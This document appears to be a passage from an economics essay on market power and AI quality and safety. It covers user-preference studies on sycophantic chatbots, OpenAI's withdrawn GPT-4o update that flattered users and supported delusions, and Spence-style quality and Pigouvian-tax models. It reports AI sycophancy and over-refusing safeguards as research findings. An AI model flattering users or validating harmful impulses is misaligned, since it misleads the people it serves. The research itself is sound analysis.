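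However, the live chats in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared approval with condemnation. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people enjoy condemnation, so a preference for approval over it does not show that they prefer flattery to tact. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people said they would do, and nobody had to pay for a chatbot or come back to one.

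Another experiment did include a middle option. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it had understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice, which suggests that many of them wanted company rather than guidance.

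*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four versions of a chatbot in everyday tasks. Users gave the objective version an average of 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering one. But the ordinary version did about as well as the flattering versions and had the highest average satisfaction, 4.41 against 3.76 for the objective version. People exchanged about the same number of messages with each version. Users seem to have disliked bluntness without wanting more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

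The strongest evidence against the idea that users want ever more flattery comes from an experiment in which choices had consequences. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 Americans each made decisions in ten tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Before making some of the decisions, they then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning. Of the ordinary chatbot's arguments, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, compared with 77 per cent of the more sycophantic chatbot's.

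Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less likely to ask for it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10). For a random 1 per cent of participants, one of these requests determined which chatbot they got later, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

Conlon and Schwardmann also had a comparison group that decided without a chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues lacked. The ordinary chatbot flattered its users but still improved their decisions. It reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and moved people away from their initial leaning by raising points they had overlooked. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on how far people followed their initial leaning.

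These findings fit together if users like agreement up to a point. They prefer approval to condemnation, but an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot does at least as well with them as one that flatters heavily. The subject matters too, because someone deciding how to invest wants information, while someone describing a quarrel may want sympathy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time. Providers may already be close to the amount of flattery that users like best, in which case they have little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

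Users notice flattery when researchers ask them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of highly and mildly sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. It is less clear that users notice flattery while seeking advice, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often called the flattering model objective or fair. Among ChatGPT users who do notice, *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) finds some who no longer trust the model's praise and others who credit its validation with helping their mental health.

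### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably more sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, a model produces answers, and OpenAI adjusts it to make high-reward answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The new version flattered people, but it also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

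Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it chose the latter.

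OpenAI finished releasing the ChatGPT update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. By then, widespread reports described the model as excessively flattering and even supportive of delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI later called the release a mistake and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

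The A/B test is valuable evidence because it recorded how people used a real product, and OpenAI acted on the result. This commercial measure of quality favoured the less safe version, despite warnings from the company's own testers. Public complaints then quickly pushed OpenAI the other way. Both reactions are consistent with users liking moderate flattery, but neither shows what the average user wanted, because the test was small and people who complain in public are not a random sample. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users.

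The public could also see the flaw, because anyone who received lavish praise for a foolish idea could post the exchange online. A weakness in a model's defences against weapons requests gives ordinary users no such exchange to complain about, so the speed of this correction is a poor guide to how customers would respond to dangers to outsiders.

### Paying for safer models

Some evidence suggests that people would pay for protection, at least of their own data. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each participant made six choices, each time picking one of two hypothetical plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether employees or contractors could read conversations, whether the provider trained models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored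 content.

Zou estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people would choose a plan, and compared that with the effect of price. A promise that no human would read conversations raised the probability by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar in price lowered it by about one point, so the promise was worth about as much as an $11.20 monthly discount. By the same measure, participants valued the absence of sponsored answers at $6.46 and a promise not to train on their conversations at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human readers rose to $15.24.

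These are stated choices between plans that nobody had to buy. Participants' reports of their past behaviour suggest less willingness to pay. More than 80 per cent were concerned about how providers use their data, but only 18 per cent said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. This gap may partly reflect a lack of suitable or affordable plans, and around 60 per cent of participants did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Even so, the $11.20 is better evidence of how people rank these features than of what a provider could charge for them.

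Greater trust in a provider does not reliably lead to more sales either. Among people who ranked both companies' assistants, 59 per cent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT. Yet Claude was the main assistant of only 7 per cent of users, compared with 58 per cent for ChatGPT. Claude's users were slightly more likely to have a paid plan (34 per cent against 32 per cent), but 11 per cent of them had it through an employer or school. Many people also choose Claude for programming, so even a larger gap would not have shown that Claude's users were paying for trustworthiness.

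Data on what businesses buy have the same weakness. OpenRouter's customers may pay more for closed models partly for safety, but the prices do not separate safety from their other reasons. To isolate it, one would need to compare two versions of a model that differ in safety but little else.

A better measurement would require people to risk their own money. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies personalised models, uses a suitable method. Participants state the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers then pick one assistant at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing it can buy it at that cost, and anyone who bid less gets nothing.

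This gives people a reason to bid truthfully. Suppose a subscription is worth £5 to someone. If it costs £3 to provide, bidding £5 gets it for £3, while bidding £2 misses a good deal. If it costs £7, bidding £8 means paying £7 for something worth £5.

Researchers could offer the same model with and without a safeguard and compare the bids. The most informative test would use a safeguard that protects only people outside the sale, such as a check that stops an agent from breaking into strangers' computers. Zou's privacy features protect the user, and the sycophancy experiments measure how users respond to the way a model treats them. Neither kind of study measures what buyers would pay for the safety of outsiders, whom the market has the least reason to protect.

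## How a firm with market power chooses quality

Buyer-valued quality is any property of a model that raises what buyers will pay for it, such as accuracy or reliability. A provider could supply too much or too little of it even if its model never harmed an outsider. A better model benefits every buyer, but the price the provider can charge for the improvement depends on the buyers who are closest to leaving. The Spence distortion is the resulting gap between the quality the firm chooses and the best quality.

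### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

In the weekly-access example, 40,000 people buy access at $60 and value it at between $60 and $100. Suppose making the model more reliable would raise everyone's valuation by a tenth. The marginal buyer would pay $6 more, the keenest buyer $10 more, and the average buyer $8 more.

The provider can raise the price by $6 and keep all 40,000 buyers, which brings in another $240,000 a week. The buyers together value the improvement at $320,000. If it costs $280,000 a week, the provider rejects it, although it is worth more than it costs. Charging the most profitable price after the improvement, $65, would change the number of buyers but raise the provider's gain only to about $241,000.

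To state this as a rule, let x be the number of buyers and q the quality. For a given x, a firm that maximises profit raises quality until

x × (marginal buyer's valuation of a little more quality) = marginal cost of quality.

The best quality for the same number of buyers satisfies

sum of all buyers' valuations of a little more quality = marginal cost of quality.

The sum equals x times the average buyer's valuation, so the two rules differ only in whether they use the average buyer's valuation or the marginal buyer's. If the average buyer values quality more than the marginal buyer does, the firm provides too little of it.

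Spence blamed this failure on the limited information in prices. If the provider charged $66 for the more reliable model, the keenest buyers would stay whether the added reliability was worth $10, $100 or nothing to them, because they were already willing to pay far more than the price. The provider therefore can't learn from their purchases how much they value reliability. A regulator trying to set the right quality would have the same problem, because it would need the average valuation across all buyers but could observe only how buyers near the margin respond.

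### The example in full

Let x be the share of potential buyers who buy, starting with those willing to pay the most. The highest price at which a share x will buy a model of quality q is (1 − x)(1 + q). Developing the model costs q²/2, however many people use it, and serving them is free.

The firm's revenue is x(1 − x)(1 + q). At any quality, this is largest when x = 0.5, so the firm sells to half of the potential buyers. Revenue is then 0.25(1 + q), and each extra unit of quality adds 0.25 to revenue. The marginal cost of quality is q, so the firm chooses q = 0.25 and charges 0.625.

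The same buyers gain more from quality than the firm does. The sum of (1 − x)(1 + q) over the half of the market that values the model most is a total benefit of 0.375(1 + q), so the best quality at this level of sales is 0.375. The firm chooses a lower quality entirely because the marginal buyer values a unit of quality at 0.5, while the average buyer values it at 0.75. If everyone had the model, the total benefit would be 0.5(1 + q), and the best quality would be 0.5.

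| Outcome | Sales | Quality | Total benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| Best quality at the firm's sales | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.445 |
| Firm's quality, everyone served | 1 | 0.25 | 0.594 |
| Social optimum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Most of the loss comes from the high price, which excludes half of the market. Correcting quality alone closes about 4 per cent of the gap between the firm's choice and the social optimum. Serving everyone at the existing quality closes 83 per cent, but would require a price of zero. If the firm needs the markup to pay for development, the second row is the second-best optimum.

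### Too much quality

The distortion reverses when the marginal buyer cares more about quality than the average buyer. Suppose the demand price is 1 − x + xq, with the same costs. The keenest buyer now gains nothing from higher quality, and the gain rises steadily towards the most reluctant buyers.

With sales held at 0.5, the marginal buyer values a unit of quality at 0.5. The firm can charge half of the market that much more, so an extra unit again brings in 0.25 and the firm picks q = 0.25. But the average buyer values the unit at only 0.25, so all buyers together gain 0.125 from it, and the firm provides twice the best quality of 0.125.

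If the firm can also choose its sales, it serves the whole market and sets quality at 1, again twice the best level, which is now 0.5. It overspends on quality because raising it to 1 makes every buyer value the product at the same amount, exactly 1, so the firm can collect all of that value with one price.

In an example from *201 Notes* (Zhang, 2012), whether a newspaper carries too many or too few advertisements depends on who its marginal reader is. More educated readers get more out of the newspaper but also mind its advertisements more. If the newspaper has a positive price, the marginal reader is the least educated one, who minds the advertisements least, so it carries too many. If the publisher in effect pays people to take the newspaper, and it has so many advertisements that reading it is a chore, only less educated people read it. The marginal reader is then the most educated of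 them, who minds the advertisements most, so the newspaper carries too few.

If all buyers value an improvement equally, the marginal buyer values it as much as the average buyer does, and the firm provides the right quality for the number of buyers it serves. The market failure therefore depends on differences between buyers as well as on market power.

### Heavy users and late adopters

Which case fits AI depends on which customers are close to leaving and what they want. A lawyer might use a chatbot all day, while a colleague uses it once a week and is thinking of cancelling. Fewer errors would save the lawyer hours of checking and the colleague a few minutes. If both pay the same subscription, the provider can charge for reliability only what it is worth to the colleague, so it provides too little reliability.

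Late adopters could have the opposite effect. A hospital may have refused to buy a model because mistakes would be so damaging to it, while existing customers use the model for drafts that they check anyway. Greater reliability would then win the marginal buyer, and the provider may spend more on it than its buyers as a group would want.

When businesses pay by the amount of text processed, the marginal purchase can be another task from an existing customer rather than a first purchase by a new one. A company might begin with tasks where errors do little harm, such as summarising meetings, and move on to insurance claims only once errors are rare. If so, reliability matters more for the tasks it is about to add than for most of those it already gives the model.

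Competition also changes which customers are marginal. A large software company that is unlikely to give up AI may still readily switch to another provider, so its provider gives its wishes a lot of weight. The economist Sibly models a similar effect. In the model, a firm that cannot charge each type of customer a different price shifts quality in favour of the type that dominates its decisions. This might apply to an AI provider that depends on a few large customers.

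The argument that firms with market power provide too little reliability is strongest for consumer subscriptions, where many heavy users are attached to one product and pay the same as light users. It is weaker for business customers. Neither conclusion is based on measurement. Researchers could measure the distortion with the bidding method described earlier, by comparing the extra amount that people who barely want the model bid for an improved version with the extra amount bid by those who want it most.

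The distortion can also affect which improvements a provider makes. The provider might spend about the right amount on quality overall, but too much of it on a pleasant tone that attracts casual users and too little on accuracy on long tasks.

### Comparisons at different levels of sales

Most of the comparisons so far have held sales fixed. In an article published a year after Spence's, Eytan Sheshinski compared the firm's joint choice of quantity and quality with the social optimum. His examples of quality include product reliability and transport safety.

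When sales can differ, few general conclusions hold. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, summarise Sheshinski's result for the case in which the marginal buyer values quality less than keener buyers do. In that case, his analysis rules out only a price below the social optimum combined with quality above it. The firm may still set both price and quality above the social optimum, although its quality is too low for the sales it makes.

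According to Ellison's lecture slides *Monopoly* (2022), the firm attends to the marginal buyer, which often lowers quality, but it also serves fewer people, and those are the ones who care most about quality. The two effects can cancel, as they do if quality in the main example costs q²/2 for each buyer served instead of q²/2 once.

| Cost of quality | Firm's sales and quality | Best quality at the firm's sales | Best sales and quality |
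|---|---|---|---|
| q²/2 once | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 and 0.5 |
| q²/2 per buyer | 0.451 and 0.549 | 0.774 | 0.903 and 0.549 |

In the second row, the firm provides the socially optimal quality but sells to half as many people. That quality is still too low for the buyers it serves, because they are unusually keen and would benefit from a better product. A regulator who compared only the two quality figures would miss both problems.

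In the first row, both effects lower quality. When an improvement has a one-off cost, each additional buyer gives the firm more reason to make it, so a firm that restricts its sales has less reason to improve its product. Training a model, testing it and repairing it before release are mostly one-off costs, whereas letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or having a second model check each answer, costs money every time. The risk that a high price will also reduce quality is therefore greater for work done before release.

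Amir and colleagues construct an example in which the firm charges less than the socially optimal price. Quality ranges from 1 to 3, and the cost per unit is the square of the quality. The firm sells quality 1 at a price of 2, while the social optimum is quality 3 at a price of 9. The firm also sells more than four times the socially optimal number of units. Many buyers of the cheap product would have been better off with a good one, so a low price does not rule out a distortion caused by market power.

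If the price is fixed, the firm always provides too little quality for that price. A better product at the same price benefits everyone who already buys it, but the firm earns more only from the additional buyers it attracts. With the price held at 0.625 in the main example, the firm still picks a quality of 0.25, but the best quality at that price is about 0.58. This is higher than the social optimum of 0.5 because better quality also brings in some of the people the high price keeps out.

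This result may matter for AI because developers of closed models often release a new version at the old version's price. If habit or a rival's prices have effectively fixed the price, a provider has no reason to consider how much existing customers benefit from an improvement, except where it stops them from leaving. The result may not apply to a provider that could change its price but chooses not to.

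### Sibly's refinements

Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, describes a kind of quality that people value but that doesn't lead them to buy more. For example, households like high water pressure in case of fire, but they don't use more water because of it. A company that charges by the litre earns nothing from this benefit, so it picks whatever pressure makes supply cheapest. Under two common types of cost, that pressure is below the efficient level.

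AI customers who pay by the token may be in a similar position. A business might value knowing that a model will keep working during an emergency, without using the model more in an ordinary month. The AI firm would earn nothing extra for that reliability from a usage fee, but might from an annual access fee.

Sibly also proposes a more practical test for regulators: whether buyers as a group would be better off if the firm improved quality slightly and raised the price just enough to keep the amount bought unchanged. If they would, quality is too low for that amount of output. A regulator could ask this in a survey. The usual theoretical shortcut is to check whether the value of quality rises or falls steadily from the keenest buyer to the marginal one. Sibly objects that it does neither under many realistic demand curves, and that nobody observes how the keenest buyers would respond.

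Sibly (2006), in *Examining Quality Distortion*, separates two effects of market power. The firm restricts output, and it may also choose the wrong balance between output and quality. He calls quality skewed if the same spending on a different balance would have produced more benefit. In his main example, the firm's quality is half the social optimum but still too high relative to sales, because serving more people would cost nothing. The balance can also be right while output is too low, for instance when quality multiplies the benefit from each unit and the last unit benefits the buyer as much as the average one. In some of these cases, the firm's quality matches the social optimum.

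Even with Sibly's split, quality could be too high or too low overall. Sibly notes that Spence called his own results "somewhat discouraging". Later refinements have made the conditions for each outcome clearer, but they have not removed the ambiguity.

### Selling several versions

A firm can partly overcome the limits of a single price by selling versions of different quality. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) models a seller that knows how tastes vary across the market but cannot tell buyers apart before a sale, so it offers a menu of qualities and prices and lets them choose.

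Suppose 200 casual buyers value each point of quality at $4, and 100 keen buyers value it at $6. Supplying one buyer with a product of quality q costs q²/2 dollars. The efficient quality is 4 for casual buyers and 6 for keen ones, because at those levels a small increase in quality would cost as much as it is worth to the buyer.

If the firm could recognise each buyer, it would sell quality 4 to casual buyers for $16 and quality 6 to keen buyers for $36, the most each group would pay. But if buyers can choose either version, keen buyers will choose the cheaper one. They value it at $24, so they gain $8 by buying it for $16 and nothing by buying the better version for $36. To keep them on the better version, the firm has to cut that version's price to $28. It then makes a profit of $1,600 from casual buyers and $1,000 from keen ones.

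The firm earns more by making the cheaper version worse. If it lowers that version's quality to 3 and its price to $12, profit from casual buyers falls by $100. But keen buyers now find the cheaper version less tempting, so the firm can charge them $30 instead of $28, which brings in $200 more. Total profit rises from $2,600 to $2,700.

How much the firm degrades the cheaper version depends on how many buyers are in each group. If there were two keen buyers for every casual one, the firm would maximize profit by cutting the cheaper version's quality to zero, so casual buyers would get nothing.

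Mussa and Rosen find that when there are many types of buyer, only those who value quality most get the version they would have bought in a competitive market. Nearly everyone else gets a worse one, and some people who would have bought in a competitive market buy nothing. In one of their examples, the firm serves half as many people as competing sellers would. The buyers who value quality most still lose the most from the lack of competition, because they pay much higher prices for the same quality.

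How the firm charges also affects its choice of quality. Mussa and Rosen assume that each buyer takes one unit, but a business may buy millions of tokens. *Vertical Product Differentiation with Linear Pricing* (Sibly, 2008) studies versions sold at a constant price per unit. In this model, if the types of buyer rank consistently in how much they value the product, offering several versions distorts quality only when their markups differ substantially. Comparing the markups on a provider's large and small models would therefore help show whether offering both distorts quality.

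### Versions of a product that is costly only once

Mussa and Rosen assume that each unit of a better version costs more to make. Dall’Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, assume instead that the seller pays once to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. Degrading the product then saves nothing, so the efficient policy is to give everyone the best version. In their model, the seller develops a best version that is below the efficient quality, so even the keenest buyers get less than the efficient quality, unlike in Mussa and Rosen's model. The seller may also give degraded copies to less keen buyers.

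Suppose developing quality q for the same 300 buyers has a one-time cost of $50q², so the marginal cost of quality is $100q. The firm can sell one version to everyone at $4 per point of quality. Another point then brings in $1,200, so the firm chooses a quality of 12. All buyers together value another point at $1,400, so the best quality is 14. Casual buyers get the same version as everyone else, which leaves only the ordinary Spence distortion.

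The firm again sells a degraded version if buyers place the same value on basic uses but different values on advanced ones. Suppose casual buyers value each point beyond the fifth at only $1, while keen buyers still value it at $6. A sixth point would bring in $300 if sold to everyone, but $600 if sold only to keen buyers. The firm therefore develops quality 6 and sells casual buyers a version reduced to 5, although the full version would cost no more to supply. The best policy for society would be to develop quality 8 and supply it to everyone.

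Banning versions would not help in this example. The firm would develop quality 5 and sell it to everyone, so casual buyers would get the same quality as before and keen buyers would get less. Dall'Ara and Sartori find the same tension in their model, where a ban gives a larger share of buyers the undegraded product but leads the seller to invest less in it. They also find that competition lowers the best quality further, though more buyers then get an undegraded version. The competition result assumes that firms choose quality before setting prices, and that price competition drives the price of the second-best product to zero. Closed AI models do not sell at prices near zero, so this result is a poor guide to the present market.

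When development is a one-off cost, a firm also chooses higher quality in a larger market. If the main example had twice as many potential buyers, the firm would raise quality from 0.25 to 0.5. If two firms each had half of the original buyers and charged the same price, each would choose 0.125. A large market share can therefore improve quality even while market power distorts it. When all the costs of quality are per buyer, as in Mussa and Rosen's model, market size does not affect quality.

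AI providers face both kinds of cost. A smaller model is usually cheaper to run, so its lower price may reflect that saving rather than an attempt to protect the price of the larger model. Usage limits may also reflect cost, since every answer takes computing power. A better sign of deliberate degradation would be withholding a feature from a cheaper plan when including it would cost almost nothing. Some safeguards might be features of this kind.

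## Market power and harm to outsiders together

So far the quality model has included only a firm and its buyers. Once it includes outsiders, a firm with market power has two reasons to supply too little safety. It responds to the marginal buyer instead of the average buyer, and it ignores any harm that it doesn't pay for. But market power also tends to reduce harm, because a firm that charges a high price sells less, and fewer units of a harmful product usually do less harm.

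### Splitting the shortfall

For a given number of buyers x, a firm that pays no damages raises safety until

x × (marginal buyer's valuation of a little more safety) = marginal cost of safety.

The best safety at the same sales satisfies

x × (average buyer's valuation of a little more safety) + harm to outsiders that it prevents = marginal cost of safety.

The two left-hand sides differ by the Spence distortion and by the harm to outsiders.

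We can put numbers on the two parts by adding safety s, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the earlier example. The highest price at which a share x of potential buyers will buy is now (1 − x)(1 + q + 0.2s), so buyers value safety a fifth as much as quality. Safety costs s²/2 to develop, just as quality costs q²/2. Each unit sold does harm of 0.3(1 − s) to outsiders, and the firm pays for none of it.

The firm still sells to half of the market and chooses a quality of 0.25. An extra unit of safety would raise its revenue by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Since the marginal cost of safety is s, the firm sets s = 0.05. With sales held at half of the market, the best quality for society is still 0.375, and the best safety is 0.225.

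| Part of the value of one more unit of safety, at sales of 0.5 | Amount | Does the firm count it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm can charge, set by the marginal buyer | 0.050 | Yes |
| What buyers gain beyond that | 0.025 | No, because of the Spence distortion |
| Harm to outsiders that it prevents | 0.150 | No, because the firm pays no damages |
| Total | 0.225 | |

The firm therefore supplies two-thirds of the optimal quality but less than a quarter of the optimal safety. The Spence distortion causes one-seventh of the safety shortfall, and the firm's disregard for harm to outsiders causes the rest.

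These proportions depend on how much buyers value safety. Suppose one more unit of safety is worth k to the keenest buyer and prevents harm of h for each unit sold. In this example, the Spence part of the shortfall is 0.125k and the external part is 0.5h, so the Spence part is larger only if k is more than four times h. That might be true of protection against false answers, where buyers suffer most of the harm, but hardly of protection against cyberattacks on strangers. If buyers don't value a safeguard at all, k is zero and the whole shortfall at a given level of sales comes from external harm.

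If buyers dislike a safeguard, for instance because it blocks some legitimate requests, k is negative and the Spence distortion changes direction. With k = −0.2, the average buyer dislikes the safeguard more than the marginal buyer does, so the firm underestimates the inconvenience. The best level at sales of 0.5 would be 0.075, but a firm that paid no damages would still provide none. A firm that paid for all the harm and kept its sales at 0.5 would be slightly too cautious and choose 0.1, because its heaviest users would stay despite the extra refusals.

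### Harm per unit and total harm

If society could choose sales as well, the best combination would be sales of about 0.88, quality of 0.49 and safety of 0.36. The price would be 0.19, equal to the harm each unit does to outsiders at that level of safety.

| Outcome | Sales | Quality | Safety | Harm per unit | Total harm | Total benefit minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's choice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.143 | 0.298 |
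| Best quality and safety at the firm's sales | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.116 | 0.321 |
| Firm's quality and safety, price of zero | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Social optimum | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.416 |

At the social optimum, each unit does a third less harm than under the firm's choice, but total harm is 18 per cent higher because many more people use the product. Similarly, if an AI provider halved its rate of harmful answers while use tripled, the number of harmful answers would rise by 50 per cent. Its safety record would look worse measured by incidents per year but better measured by incidents per million conversations.

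Neither total harm nor the rate of harm is enough to judge a firm by. A firm can reduce total harm to zero by selling nothing, and a very low rate of harm could cost far more than it is worth. In the example, safety has a one-off cost, so the best level of safety rises from 0.225 to 0.36 when sales can rise too.

The third row shows the effect of removing only the high price. Total harm doubles. Buyers and the firm together gain 0.158 from the extra sales and outsiders lose 0.143, so society gains slightly. If the harm coefficient were above about 0.33 instead of 0.3, society would lose. A cheaper product can therefore make society worse off if the firm sells it with the level of safety it chose for itself.

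Even then, some price cut could be worthwhile. The marginal buyer pays 0.63 for a unit that costs nothing to supply and causes harm of 0.285, so the first few extra sales would bring more benefit than harm. At the quality and safety it chooses, the firm would be selling too much only if the harm coefficient were above about 0.66.

### Buchanan on the polluting monopolist

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of damage their pollution does. In 1969, James Buchanan pointed out a difficulty with this when the polluter is a monopolist. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) summarises his argument that correcting for the monopoly requires more output while correcting for the pollution requires less, so nobody can know in advance whether a tax is desirable at all.

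In the weekly-access example, the provider charges $60 for access that costs $20 to serve, and this markup already discourages buyers as much as a $40 tax on a competitive industry would. If each buyer exposed outsiders to $40 of expected harm, $60 would be the right price, although the provider did not set it to account for that harm. If the harm is only $10, the right price is $30, the serving cost plus the harm. A $10 tax per buyer would then make things worse, because the provider would raise its price to $65 and lose another 5,000 buyers. Access would have been worth about $62.50 to each of them and cost the provider and outsiders $30, so society would lose about $160,000 a week.

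That calculation assumes that the firm can reduce harm only by selling less. A firm that can also make its product safer has a second way to reduce what it owes. In the example with safety, charging the firm for all the harm raises safety from 0.05 to about 0.17 and cuts sales from 0.5 to 0.4. Harm falls by 0.042, but the lost output and the extra development cost come to 0.074, so Buchanan's objection still holds with these numbers.

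Other economists later worked out how large such a tax should be. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, gives the formula for a monopolist, which A. H. Barnett derived in 1980:

best tax = marginal damage − (price − marginal cost) × (output lost for each unit of pollution avoided).

Marginal cost here includes the tax the firm pays. The last term is small if the firm can cut pollution without producing much less, and the best tax is then close to the full damage. The term is large if the firm can pollute less only by producing less. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a provider that had to pay for harm would build better safeguards or turn customers away.

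Adding a second firm can reverse the conclusion. Simpson's paper studies two firms that sell the same product but have different costs, where each chooses its output taking the other's as given. If the larger firm doesn't pollute, a tax shifts production to it from its dirtier, less efficient rival, so the best tax can exceed the damage. A similar shift could occur between AI providers if the larger one also had better safeguards, because a charge for harm would raise its rival's costs more than its own. Simpson doubts that regulators could ever tell which case applies to a particular industry, and thinks a tax equal to the damage may still be the best rule in practice.

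Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, are more moderate than Buchanan and find that a pollution tax can still help under monopoly if the monopoly distortion is small. This matters for frontier AI firms, which have considerable market power but face rivals that limit what they can charge.

Fullerton and Metcalf add the labour market. A limit on pollution raises prices, so an hour's wage buys less, which discourages work that income taxes already discourage. Monopoly prices make this worse. The limit also reduces monopoly profits, which leaves people poorer and so more inclined to work, but this effect is smaller for reasonable values of the model's parameters. On balance, monopoly reduces the gain from limiting pollution.

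### A monopolist that chooses environmental quality

Buchanan's argument assumes the product is fixed. Amir and colleagues let a monopolist choose both the price and the environmental quality of its product, and their results undermine the assumption that market power means lower sales.

In the example described earlier, the monopolist sells more than four times as much as a social planner would, at a lower quality. The example doesn't include any harm from these sales. But if each unit of the low-quality product did three times as much harm as a unit of the high-quality one, the monopolist would cause about 14 times as much total harm as the planner. Lower quality and higher output would both increase the harm, so outsiders would not get the protection that restricted output can give.

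Amir and colleagues also identify when the firm's quality is too low, for a family of demand curves in which elasticity depends on quality but not on price. The firm supplies too little quality if better quality makes buyers less sensitive to price, and too much if it makes them more sensitive. This is because the most the market could be worth to society, relative to the firm's profit, rises as demand becomes less elastic. It is about 3.4 times the profit at an elasticity of 3, and 4 times at an elasticity of 2. At the quality that maximises profit, a slight improvement leaves profit almost unchanged, but society still gains if the improvement makes demand less elastic. The result requires the firm's choice to lie strictly between the lowest and highest quality available.

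Despite its subject, the model leaves out harm to outsiders. It measures welfare as profit plus consumer surplus and subtracts nothing for pollution. Amir and colleagues defend this in two ways. They suggest first that buyers might care about the environment as much as a planner would, so that what they are willing to pay already includes the damage. They concede that this is uncommon but think it may be nearly true in the Nordic countries. Second, they suggest that the damage might be small enough for nature to repair, as with fruit and vegetables. They acknowledge that cars fit the model less well.

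The first defence would require AI customers to value the safety of strangers as much as the strangers do. Evidence on green products suggests caution about this. Amir and colleagues cite surveys in which the health benefits of organic food often matter more than its environmental benefits to what people are willing to pay. They also note that people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay. Their results therefore apply best to safety that protects the buyer. When safety protects outsiders, the harm to them has to be counted separately, as in the example with s.

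*Pigouvian Taxes Under Imperfect Competition If Consumption Depends on Emissions* (Ebert and von dem Hagen, 1998) shows that when buyers care about part of the harm, a regulator always needs two instruments to bring a monopoly to the social optimum, one for the amount sold and one for the harm.

### When lower AI sales protect outsiders

Some harm from AI grows with use. More conversations lead to more false answers, and more agents to more accidents. A high price reduces use, so it gives outsiders some protection from this kind of harm, as in Buchanan's case.

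Harm can even grow faster than use. Sukwoong Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a business that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on preventing security breaches. Wider use makes a breach both more likely and more damaging. The expected loss is

(use / (use + security spending)) × damage, where the damage is proportional to use.

If use and security spending start out equal and use alone doubles, the expected loss rises about 2.7-fold. If the business also doubles its security spending, the loss only doubles. Choi assumes this relationship, rather than estimating it from data, for businesses whose controls on AI systems lag behind what the systems can do. Where it holds, a high price that limited use would reduce harm by a larger percentage than it reduced sales.

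The way providers charge weakens this protection. A high monthly fee keeps some people from subscribing, but it doesn't limit use by subscribers, who include the heaviest users. But usage-based prices give business customers a reason to limit their use on every task.

A high price also excludes the wrong people, because it turns away those who value the model least. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars with the model's help will still pay $60 a week. If everyone who would misuse the model values it at more than $60, raising the price from $20 to $60 halves the number of buyers and prevents no misuse. The increase could prevent more if the misuse came mainly from people who send spam for tiny returns.

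Some of the people a monopolist turns away will use something else. Suppose, in the example with safety, the excluded half of the market uses a free open-weight model with no safeguards, which does harm of 0.3 per user. Total harm is then 0.293, slightly more than if the firm had served everyone. Buchanan's offset works only if people who don't buy from the monopolist go without, but AI users often have a cheaper alternative.

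### Catastrophes and the number of customers

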